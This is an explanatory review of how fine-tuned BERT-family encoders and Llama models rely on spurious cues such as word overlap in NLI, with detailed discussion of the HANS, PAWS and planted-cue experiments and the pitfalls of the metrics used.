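# Spurious cues in fine-tuned BERT and in large language models: what scale and instruction tuning change

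## What a spurious cue is and how reliance on it is measured

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it, because the actor paid the doctor. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) used this pair to illustrate a rule they suspected language models of following: a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The rule often works. For example, it correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". But it also predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails the same hypothesis, which is wrong.

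Word overlap is a spurious cue here, meaning a feature of the input that goes with a label in some data but does not make the label correct. Shortcut reliance is how much a model's predictions follow such a cue instead of the intended task. Cues can be natural, meaning already present in a dataset or in ordinary text, or planted by experimenters. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) surveys the common kinds: single words (such as "never" or "no", which go with contradiction), overlap between two texts, the position of an answer in a passage, and writing style.

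Ordinary testing does not catch reliance on a spurious cue. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show why with a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each have separated the training pictures, so a test drawn from the same source could not show which rule the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on similar test data but fails on data that differ systematically. In NLP, researchers usually measure reliance on a cue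 with a cue-reversed test set, in which the cue points to the wrong label.

### Models and ways of adapting them

An encoder model such as BERT reads the whole text at once, and researchers usually train it to output a label. In pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of unlabelled text, BERT learned to predict hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. RoBERTa is a similar model with a revised pretraining procedure. A decoder model, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), so it can answer a question by continuing the text.

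Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task, and it changes the model's weights. For NLI, the standard source of examples is MNLI, a collection of about 433,000 labelled sentence pairs, roughly 90% of them for training. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts a few solved examples in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Instruction tuning, like fine-tuning, changes the weights. Developers train the model on many tasks phrased as instructions, and often afterwards on human preferences between answers. A base model has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned.

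### Where a model can learn a cue

Each of these stages can supply a cue. In fine-tuning, the cue comes from the labelled data. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, and found that 2,158 supported the overlap rule and 261 contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation in the premise but none in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them with a second cue without giving up the overlap rule. The imbalance probably arises because, as Du and colleagues point out, deleting words from the premise is an easy way for people to write an entailed hypothesis.

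The examples in a prompt can also introduce spurious cues on a small scale. If every positive review in the prompt contains the same odd word, a model may associate that word with the positive label. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that language models pick up such cues "even without parameter updates". These cues disappear when the user changes the prompt.

Instruction-tuning data can also link features of a task or its wording to particular answers, though Song, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, found little research on this. From pretraining text, models learn to prefer frequent words and remembered facts. In an example from Song and colleagues, a model reads "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" and labels Gates as Microsoft's founder, although the sentence describes him as a visitor.

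Keeping these sources apart shows how the two surveys' different conclusions about model size can both hold. Du and colleagues, who drew mainly on fine-tuned encoders with fewer than a billion parameters (their "large language models" include BERT), conclude that larger models depend less on cues. Song and colleagues conclude that size does not help and often increases reliance on cues. They drew on prompted models, where a larger model is better at learning whatever mapping the prompt contains, including a spurious one.

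### Three measures

The cue gap is the plainest measure of reliance:

cue gap = accuracy where the cue points to the right label − accuracy where it points to the wrong label

Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, use a version of it that they call the HEUR score, short for "heuristic". They compute it only on pairs with high word overlap, half of which fit the overlap rule and half of which break it:

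HEUR = accuracy on cue-consistent pairs − accuracy on cue-inconsistent pairs

One of their BERT models scored 97.3% on the first half and 3.6% on the second, a HEUR of 93.7. Other papers use similar measures under other names. For instance, the "robustness gap" in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) is accuracy on a biased test set minus accuracy on a harder set in which every example contains a spurious token.

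Worst-group accuracy starts from a different idea. Sort the test items into groups g, one for each combination of label and cue, and report the lowest accuracy among them:

worst-group accuracy = minimum over g of P(prediction = label | g)

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls worst-group accuracy the most common metric in the field. (Its formula uses ≠ where it should use =, so as printed it counts errors.) *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) applied the metric to MNLI, split into six groups by the three labels and whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. A fine-tuned BERT was 82.5% accurate on average but only 65.7% accurate on its worst group. The smallest group, entailment with a negation word, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

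An invented test with three imaginary models illustrates the differences. The test has 400 pairs, 100 in each of four groups. High overlap counts as a cue for entailment and low overlap as a cue for non-entailment. All figures are percentages or differences between percentages.

| | Cue points to | Leans on overlap | Guesses | Always "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap, entailment | right label | 96 | 50 | 100 |
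| High overlap, non-entailment | wrong label | 36 | 50 | 0 |
| Low overlap, non-entailment | right label | 94 | 50 | 0 |
| Low overlap, entailment | wrong label | 74 | 50 | 100 |
| Overall accuracy | | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| HEUR (high overlap only) | | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Cue gap (all four groups) | | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 36 | 50 | 0 |

For the model that relies on overlap, HEUR is 96 − 36 = 60. The cue gap is the average for the two groups where the cue is right (95) minus the average for the two where it is wrong (55), which is 40. The worst group is the high-overlap pairs without entailment, at 36.

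### Two ways the measures mislead

The guessing model does better on every measure of reliance in the table than the model that can partly do the task. It has no gap, and its worst-group accuracy is 14 points higher. It looks robust only because its accuracy is already at chance. Real comparisons are rarely this extreme, but the same effect occurs in milder forms. Suppose that on a two-label task, a large model scores 90% on ordinary pairs and 70% on cue-reversed ones, while a small model scores 54% and 50%. The small model's accuracy drops by 4 points and the large model's by 20, but the small model is less accurate on both sets.

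Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, gave BERT the NLI task as a fill-in-the-blank question, with no fine-tuning, and tested it on HANS, the high-overlap test set of McCoy and colleagues. BERT scored 57.5% on the entailment half and 53.1% on the non-entailment half, and they concluded that the overlap bias does not come from pretraining. The small gap shows that the untuned model was not following overlap. It is weaker evidence that pretraining left no leaning towards overlap, because the model could barely do the task. It scored 42.0% on MNLI, where guessing among three labels gets about 33%. After fine-tuning on only 16 examples, the HANS scores were already 73.2% and 34.4%, though these varied a lot between runs.

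Even a model that guesses at random can show a gap between its accuracies on HANS. As *Generalization in NLI* (2021) notes, a model trained on MNLI chooses among three labels, while HANS has two, with contradiction and neutral both counting as non-entailment. Random guessing would therefore score about 33% on entailment and 67% on non-entailment, a HEUR of −33. Gaps can also be adjusted for differences in ability between models. In research on images, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) fits a line across 89 models that predicts accuracy on images with few spurious features from accuracy on images with many, then scores each model by how far it lies above or below the line. Without such an adjustment, a gap means little unless the accuracies are reported with it.

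The last column of the table shows the opposite error. A model that always answers "entailment" gets the highest possible HEUR, 100, though overlap has no effect on its answers. Let h be the share of high-overlap pairs to which a model answers "entailment", and l the same share for low-overlap pairs. On the entailed high-overlap pairs, accuracy is the share of "entailment" answers; on the non-entailed ones, it is one minus that share. Subtracting the second accuracy from the first gives HEUR = 2h − 1 when the groups are equal in size. This formula leaves out the low-overlap pairs, so HEUR does not distinguish a model that answers "entailment" because of the overlap from one that always does. The cue gap over all four groups is h − l, the change in the share of "entailment" answers as overlap goes from low to high. For the model that relies on overlap, h is 80% and l is 40%, so the cue gap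 is 40 points.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) reports that models with standard training "almost always predict entailment" on HANS. When Rajaee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 128 examples, it scored 99.9% on the entailed half of HANS and 0.1% on the other half. Those scores alone are consistent with either relying on word overlap or answering "entailment" regardless of overlap. Testing a model on low-overlap pairs helps distinguish the two. Rajaee and colleagues also tested BERT with full MNLI fine-tuning on another NLI dataset, SNLI, sorted by overlap. With full overlap, BERT got 99.7% of entailed pairs right and 13.3% of the rest. With overlap above zero but below 20%, the figures were 55.5% and 96.7%. If both labels are given equal weight, this model answered "entailment" for about 93% of full-overlap pairs and about 29% of low-overlap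 pairs, so it was not simply repeating one answer.

Even a well-controlled gap is a correlation, and the pairs that break the rule may be harder for some unrelated reason. A cue's presence in the training data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. To address both problems, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) identified ten surface patterns associated with a label in MNLI and tested whether a model over-predicts that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences, and the study measured how much the model's probability for the associated label fell. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Neither used the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio with its label was 10.01, compared with 2.86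 for the familiar cue word "never". The edits sometimes removed several patterns at once, so the measured effects are upper limits for each one.

### Why "BERT versus an LLM" is several comparisons

A typical comparison sets a fine-tuned BERT against a prompted GPT model, and the two differ in at least four ways. The first is size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, nearly 500 times as many as RoBERTa-large. The second is pretraining text, and the third is architecture, encoder or decoder, with the pretraining objective that goes with it. The fourth is the method of adaptation, which may matter most for a cue like word overlap. A model that is only prompted has not been fine-tuned on the 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the word-overlap rule, so it has had less opportunity to learn that rule.

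Any of these could change the result by itself. Du and colleagues cite work in which RoBERTa-base beat BERT-base by around 20% on HANS with a similar number of parameters, so size cannot explain that difference. They also describe a study in which RoBERTa-large did well on overlap tests when researchers only prompted it, but came to rely on the overlap rule as they fine-tuned it on more labelled data. Size and pretraining were constant in that study, and only the adaptation changed.

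Song and colleagues warn that large language models tend to do well on benchmarks that were in their training text. HANS has been public since 2019, so a recent model's high score on it may be partly due to memorization.

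## Word overlap in fine-tuned encoders, from BERT-tiny to RoBERTa-large

Most of the evidence on word overlap comes from encoders fine-tuned on MNLI between 2019 and 2022. These ranged from about 4 million to 355 million parameters, so their results are an early test of whether size helps, though even the largest is very small by present standards. Researchers have since given HANS, the test used on these encoders, to prompted models and to Llama 2 Chat, so the encoder results now serve as a historical baseline.

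### How HANS works

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) contains 30,000 sentence pairs that test for three rules a model might learn from MNLI. A model that follows one of these rules predicts entailment whenever the hypothesis fits the rule's description in the second column.

| Rule | The hypothesis... | Rule works | Rule fails | MNLI pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | uses only words from the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 2,158 / 261 |
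| Subsequence | is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced | 1,274 / 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept | 1,004 / 58 |

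The constituent rule is a special case of the subsequence rule, which is a special case of the lexical overlap rule. In the last column, the 58 exceptions to the constituent rule are therefore among the 72 exceptions to the subsequence rule, which are among the 261 exceptions to the lexical overlap rule.

For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it fails, and generated 1,000 pairs from each. They kept the categories separate, so a lexical overlap pair in HANS never fits either of the two narrower rules. They also tried to remove other reasons for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject "The lawyer visited the doctors" as an unlikely event. If a test depends on a verb that can take two grammatical patterns, that verb appears at least 50 times in MNLI in each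 pattern.

### BERT's original failure

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base (110 million parameters), which reached 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it scored 95% for lexical overlap, 99% for subsequence and 98% for constituent on pairs where the rules work, but 16%, 4% and 16% on pairs where they fail. Three older models without pretraining scored between 1% and 11% on the latter pairs, so BERT was somewhat better than they were at lexical overlap.

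BERT correctly rejected 39% of the pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that swap subject and object. Ignorance of grammar probably doesn't explain these errors, because earlier work had found that the same BERT model does well at subject-verb agreement, which requires telling a subject from an object. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the relevant information, but that MNLI did not make clear how that information bears on entailment.

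People find HANS harder than MNLI, but they do not make BERT's mistake. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with 75% on entailed pairs and 77% on the rest, and three linguists averaged 97%. (The crowd figure leaves out 105 of 200 participants, who had failed simple control questions.)

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs from the same templates to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. BERT now scored 100% in all six categories, and its MNLI accuracy did not fall. Some of this improvement apparently came from a new shortcut, which was to give every passive the label that passives had in the added data. When the only passives added were non-entailed, BERT scored 0% on entailed passives, and when the only ones added were entailed, it scored 0% on non-entailed passives. The benefit partly carried over to another dataset, made of comparisons such as "x is not more nasty than y".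 Accuracy on its non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

In 2026 Ravuru and Srivastava found the word-overlap bias again in newly fine-tuned models, and debiasing raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points.

### Size, pretraining text and the training recipe

*Generalization in NLI* compares the widest range of model sizes. Its team fine-tuned ten encoders on MNLI with two trainers, the standard one from Hugging Face and one they wrote themselves. HANS accuracy is the average over entailed and non-entailed pairs, so chance is 50%.

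| Model | Parameters (millions) | MNLI, standard trainer | HANS, standard trainer | HANS, custom trainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 | 52.3 |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
| BERT-base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 | 69.0 |
| BERT-large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 | 77.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5 | 73.1 | 77.7 |
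| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.3 | 80.0 | 82.1 |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 83.1 | 66.6 | 69.2 |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.1 | 70.6 | 70.5 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points while HANS accuracy stays at chance. Only the larger models do better on HANS. Comparing BERT-base with BERT-large gives the clearest evidence that size matters, since the two had the same pretraining text and basic design. With the standard trainer, BERT-large scores 18 points higher on HANS.

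Other changes raise the score about as much. RoBERTa-base is similar in size to BERT-base but was pretrained on roughly ten times as much text, and it scores 19 points higher. ALBERT reuses the same weights in every layer, so it has few parameters for the amount of computation it does. ALBERT-base has only 11 million parameters but beats BERT-medium by more than 15 points, so a parameter threshold is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

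BERT-base gains 15 points from the custom trainer alone, and BERT-large's advantage over it shrinks from 18 points to 9. The paper mentions batch size as a possible reason for differences between the two trainers but does not isolate the cause. Earlier publications had reported scores from 50.0% to 62.5% for BERT-base on HANS. Comparing a small model from one paper with a large model from another could therefore show a "size effect" that comes entirely from differences in training.

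### The same model, trained 100 times

Chance also plays a part. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On the HANS pairs that break the lexical overlap rule, they scored between 5% and 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. For subject-object swaps, the range was 0% to 66%. Scores varied less in the other rule-breaking categories, from 1% to 14% for subsequence and from 3% to 24% for constituent. The 16% lexical overlap score in the original 2019 paper was a fairly unlucky result, one standard deviation below the mean for these models.

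Two runs of BERT-base could differ by 50 points on this category, so a reader comparing one run per model could mistake seed variation for an effect of model design. However, seed variation does not explain the main results in *Generalization in NLI*, which are averages over at least three runs. The gaps of 18 points between sizes and 15 points between trainers are much larger than the standard deviations for BERT-base on the whole of HANS, which were 0.8 points with the standard trainer and 4 with the custom one.

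### Longer training

Bandel and colleagues measured how reliance on overlap changes during fine-tuning. They used only the lexical overlap part of HANS and reported the median of six runs after one and six epochs (passes over the training data). In the table, HEUR is the "fits" accuracy minus the "breaks" accuracy.

| Model | Fits / breaks, 1 epoch | HEUR, 1 epoch | Fits / breaks, 6 epochs | HEUR, 6 epochs | Mean accuracy, 6 epochs |
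|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 99.9 / 0.2 | 99.7 | 97.6 / 2.7 | 94.9 | 50.2 |
| BERT-base | 97.3 / 3.6 | 93.7 | 62.0 / 43.5 | 18.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 91.1 / 27.6 | 63.5 | 82.6 / 68.0 | 14.6 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 99.4 / 9.7 | 89.7 | 98.0 / 76.8 | 21.2 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.8 / 81.4 | 18.4 | 99.6 / 92.4 | 4.2 | 96.0 |

(The paper also has BERT-mini and BERT-medium, but the changes it prints for them do not match their scores, and two rows may have changed places.)

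Bandel and colleagues conclude that larger models are less prone to the overlap rule and that longer training leads models to abandon it. RoBERTa-large fits that description well, but BERT-base does not. Between one and six epochs, BERT-base's HEUR falls by 75 points, yet its mean accuracy rises only from about 50% to 53%. It answered "entailment" to 97.3% of the entailed pairs and 96.4% of the others after one epoch, and to 62.0% and 56.5% after six. It had largely stopped favouring "entailment" on these pairs, but it could still hardly tell the entailed pairs from the others. BERT-large could separate them after six epochs, answering "entailment" to 82.6% of the entailed pairs and 32.0% of the rest. The HEUR scores after six epochs, 18.5 for BERT-base and 14.6 for BERT-large, make the two models look nearly equal, although their mean accuracies differ by more than 22 points.

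Longer training also has no consistent effect across laboratories. When Rajaee and colleagues trained for 20 epochs instead of 3, BERT-base's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS rose only from 29.3% to 32.6%, and RoBERTa-base's stayed at 48.2%.

### PAWS, and overlap outside HANS

HANS comes from a small set of templates, so success on it may not carry over to other text. PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) tests the same cue in paraphrase detection. Its sentence pairs come from swapping words within sentences or translating sentences into another language and back, and people checked the results. A typical non-paraphrase pair is "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Models usually train on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), about 364,000 question pairs in which two questions with the same words are nearly always paraphrases.

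Bandel and colleagues found large gaps on PAWS for every model they tested, including ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words.

| Model | HEUR, 1 epoch | HEUR, 6 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 84.4 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 76.0 | 70.9 |
| ELECTRA-small | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | 71.8 | 54.4 |
| ELECTRA-large | 74.5 | 51.7 |

Longer training helps, but model size has no consistent effect. After six epochs, RoBERTa-large has a slightly larger gap than RoBERTa-base, and the best model, ELECTRA-large, gets only 42.0% of the non-paraphrases right. This seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that larger models do consistently better across tasks.

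The pattern differs again in the paper's third task, where models had to decide whether a passage answers a question. They were tested on 365 questions that share most of their content words with the passage. After six epochs, ELECTRA's gap was 57.1 for the small model, 35.9 for the base model and 18.8 for the large model. Training for longer made almost no difference.

RoBERTa's better pretraining may help more with HANS's simple sentences than with word overlap in general. Rajaee and colleagues found that on non-entailed SNLI pairs with full overlap, BERT-base scored 13.3% and RoBERTa-base only 17.6%. The gap was much wider on the non-entailed half of HANS, where the models scored 29.3% and 48.2%. However, Rajaee and colleagues note that SNLI has noisy labels in groups as rare as non-entailed pairs with full overlap. The bias is also narrow, since the two models got 83.0% and 92.7% of the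 non-entailed pairs right when overlap was at least 80% but not complete.

### Learning from the exceptions

In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation that covers size, pretraining and training length. Training sets such as MNLI contain a few examples that contradict the word-overlap cue. They argue that pretraining helps a model learn more from these exceptions, but does not let it work out patterns that its fine-tuning data lack.

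They counted 727 exceptions among MNLI's 393,000 training pairs. An exception is a non-entailed pair whose premise contains every word of the hypothesis. The number depends on the counting method. McCoy and colleagues had found 261, and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, found 241 in nearly the same data. All three counts are below 0.2% of the training set.

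If models learn from exceptions, removing them should lower accuracy. Tu and colleagues ranked the non-entailed pairs by overlap and removed increasing numbers of them, starting with the highest overlap. HANS accuracy fell for every model. When the removed pairs amounted to 6.4% of the training data, most pretrained models were near chance, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not change accuracy. The test does not isolate the effect of the 727 strict exceptions, because 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, many of which must have had only partial overlap.

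A smaller removal on the paraphrase task provides stronger evidence. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on QQP together with several NLI datasets, which raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 non-paraphrase pairs with full word overlap from QQP, accuracy dropped to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs instead left it at 44.3%.

Training examples that contradict the word-overlap cue are not enough on their own to stop a model from relying on it. A BERT-base model trained from random starting weights on the same MNLI pairs scored 49.9% on HANS, against 62.5% for the pretrained version. In the same experiments, BERT-large scored 71.4% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%.

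The account also explains why extra epochs can help. BERT-base's overall accuracy on held-out MNLI pairs levelled off by about the fifth epoch. Its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs with at least 80% word overlap kept rising until about the tenth, and the training loss on such pairs took more than 15 epochs to get close to zero. Stopping when overall accuracy levels off therefore ends training before the model has learned these exceptions.

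On this account, PAWS stays hard because its exceptions are rare in the training data (QQP has only 247) and difficult to learn from. To compare difficulty, Tu and colleagues trained models on about 12,000 examples from each test set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, but they struggled to reach 90% on PAWS even with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer, averaging 20.7 words against 9.2 in HANS, and have more complex grammar.

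The three rules in HANS allow a further check of this account, which these papers do not make. Of the 261 exceptions that McCoy and colleagues counted, 189 contradict only the lexical overlap rule, 58 contradict the constituent rule, and 14 contradict the subsequence rule without involving a constituent. Across the 100 runs by McCoy, Min and Linzen, mean accuracy on the rule-breaking pairs was 28% for lexical overlap, 13% for constituent and 5% for subsequence. Accuracy was higher for the rules with more exceptions, as the account predicts. However, this comparison covers only three categories, and some of the subsequence sentences mislead people too.

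### A challenge to this account

Rajaee and colleagues reached a different conclusion from another removal experiment. They used a debiasing method that further trains a fine-tuned model on about 66,000 "forgettable" MNLI examples, which a simple word-averaging model had either never learned or had learned and then forgotten. This raised BERT-base from 63.9% to 73.8% on HANS. The model still reached 71.7% when they removed the 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap from the forgettable set, and 72.3% when they removed 6,350 pairs with at least 80% overlap. They inferred that such examples are not the main reason the method works.

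That may be right about the debiasing method, but it does not refute Tu and colleagues, because the model had already trained on all of MNLI, including the exceptions, before the second round of training. The overall score also understates the loss. Removing the 782 pairs lowered accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS from 55.9% to 50.3%, but raised it on the entailed half. Most of the gain over the starting point of 29.3% remained, so something other than the strict exceptions in the second round must have contributed to it.

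### Do larger models start with an advantage?

Tu and colleagues show that larger pretrained models learn more from the exceptions, but they don't show where this ability comes from. Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models already have it before fine-tuning, because they handle unusual text better in general. They collected 3,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles too new to be in any of the models' pretraining data and ranked them by their probability under three GPT-2 models. For the most and least probable fifths, they measured each encoder's perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, where 1 is perfect. Since encoders do not predict text from left to right, they hid one word at a time and had the encoder predict it.

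| Model | Probable sentences | Improbable sentences |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 13.9 | 75.6 |
| BERT-medium | 3.2 | 16.0 |
| BERT-base | 2.5 | 11.2 |
| BERT-large | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 2.4 | 14.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 2.2 | 9.4 |

From BERT-base to BERT-large, perplexity fell by 4% on the probable sentences and 15% on the improbable ones. For RoBERTa, it fell by 8% and 33%. The larger models improved mainly on the improbable sentences, as one would expect if they are better at learning from rare cases.

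The support for the mechanism is indirect, though. Part of the contrast comes from measuring in perplexity, because a value of 2.4 has little room to fall. Taking logarithms, which turns perplexity into the average loss per word, shrinks the contrast to about 4% against 7% for BERT and 10% against 15% for RoBERTa. The smaller models are a bigger problem. From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, perplexity on improbable sentences fell from 75.6 to 16.0, a far larger improvement than any between base and large, but HANS accuracy in *Generalization in NLI* stayed at chance over the same range. An unusual Wikipedia sentence also differs from an ordinary sentence pair whose label contradicts a cue. Bandel and colleagues did not test whether models that predict improbable text better also learn faster from the exceptions in MNLI.

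## BERT and Llama models fine-tuned on the same planted cues

The encoders fine-tuned on MNLI learned a cue that was already in their data, and nobody had set its strength. With planted cues, experimenters can set the strength themselves and train an encoder and a much larger decoder on the same text. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT-base and three Llama models on text with planted cues. The Llama models' names give their size in billions of parameters: Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and Llama3-8b. They concluded that the Llama models are more robust than BERT but still vulnerable to every class of cue, and that larger models are not always more robust.

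### Seven cues in three datasets

The models predicted the star rating of Yelp reviews (one to five), the emotion in short comments from the Go Emotions dataset (neutral, amusement, joy or excitement), or a reviewer's four-level rating of a beer's palate (how it feels in the mouth). The training sets were small, with 9,500 Yelp reviews (4,500 for the style cues), 1,619 comments and 2,000 beer reviews.

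| Class | Cue | Goes with high labels | Goes with low labels | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Single term | "honestly" | no such word | Yelp, Go Emotions |
| Occurrence | Synonym | one of 15 phrases such as "to be honest" | no such phrase | Yelp, Go Emotions |
| Occurrence | Category | "I wrote this review in [a country]" | the same with a city | Yelp, Go Emotions |
| Style | Register | formal | casual | Yelp, Go Emotions |
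| Style | Author | Shakespeare | Hemingway | Yelp, Go Emotions |
| Concept | Occurrence | an added review of the aroma | an added review of the appearance | Beer |
| Concept | Correlation | an added favourable aroma review | an added unfavourable one | Beer |

The countries and cities in the test sets never appeared in training, so remembering particular names would not help a model. Llama2-70b rewrote the texts for the style cues.

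To plant the single-term cue in the Yelp data, Zhou and colleagues deleted "honestly" from every review, then inserted it at the start of a random sentence with a probability that depended on the review's rating.

| Stars | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training set and ordinary test set | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Cue-reversed test set | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

A strength parameter, λ, multiplies the probabilities in the training set. At λ = 1 they are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and at λ = 0.6 they are 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60%. The test sets always have the full-strength cue.

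Even at λ = 1, the word only partly predicts the label. A model that answered "5" whenever a review contained "honestly" and "1" otherwise would get 40% of the ordinary test set right and none of the reversed set. BERT scored 63.4% on the ordinary set, 54.0% on unmodified reviews and 36.4% on the reversed set, so it had learned something about sentiment as well as the cue.

### The gaps for BERT and the Llamas

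The main results are in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. A label's F1 combines the share of its true cases that the model finds with the share of the model's guesses at that label that are right. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over all labels. The cue gap below is macro F1 on the ordinary test set minus macro F1 on the cue-reversed one, at λ = 1.

| Data | Cue | BERT | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b | Llama3-8b |
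|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Single term | 0.310 | 0.042 | 0.562 | 0.099 |
| Yelp | Synonym | 0.203 | 0.059 | 0.142 | 0.010 |
| Yelp | Category | 0.334 | 0.043 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| Yelp | Register | 0.215 | 0.030 | 0.100 | 0.251 |
| Yelp | Author | 0.334 | 0.054 | 0.134 | 0.084 |
| Go Emotions | Single term | 0.481 | 0.320 | 0.110 | 0.229 |
| Go Emotions | Synonym | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.023 | 0.191 |
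| Go Emotions | Category | 0.427 | 0.019 | 0.010 | 0.011 |
| Go Emotions | Register | 0.491 | 0.359 | 0.367 | 0.315 |
| Go Emotions | Author | 0.451 | 0.313 | 0.340 | 0.367 |
| Beer | Concept occurrence | 0.128 | 0.010 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Beer | Concept correlation | 0.211 | 0.025 | 0.089 | 0.226 |
| Mean of the 12 | | 0.327 | 0.113 | 0.164 | 0.152 |

The means in the last row are not in the paper but follow from its figures. On average, the Llamas' gaps are between a third and a half of BERT's. The contrast is clearest for the category cue on Go Emotions, where reversing the cue lowered Llama3-8b's accuracy from 88.1% to 87.3% and BERT's from 91.5% to 33.7%.

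Three Llama gaps are larger than BERT's: Llama2-13b on "honestly" in Yelp, Llama3-8b on register in Yelp, and Llama3-8b on concept correlation. The first two are not well supported.

### Two doubtful results

The largest gap in the table, 0.562 for Llama2-13b, is one of seven Llama gaps out of 36 that Zhou and colleagues do not mark as statistically significant. Their appendix lists a spreadsheet division-by-zero error as the variance for this setting, which suggests a single run. The two accuracies behind the gap are also inconsistent, so at least one is probably a mistake. The model scored 72.7% on the ordinary test set and 17.6% on unmodified reviews, which is worse than guessing among five ratings. About half of the 10,000 reviews in the ordinary set do not contain "honestly" and are essentially the unmodified ones. A model that got only 1,760 unmodified reviews right could therefore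 get at most about 5,000 + 1,760 right on the ordinary set, or 67.6%.

Without that setting, the two sizes of Llama 2 look about equally robust, with a mean gap over the other eleven settings of 0.128 for Llama2-13b and 0.120 for Llama2-7b. Results for Llama2-13b varied a lot between runs, though.

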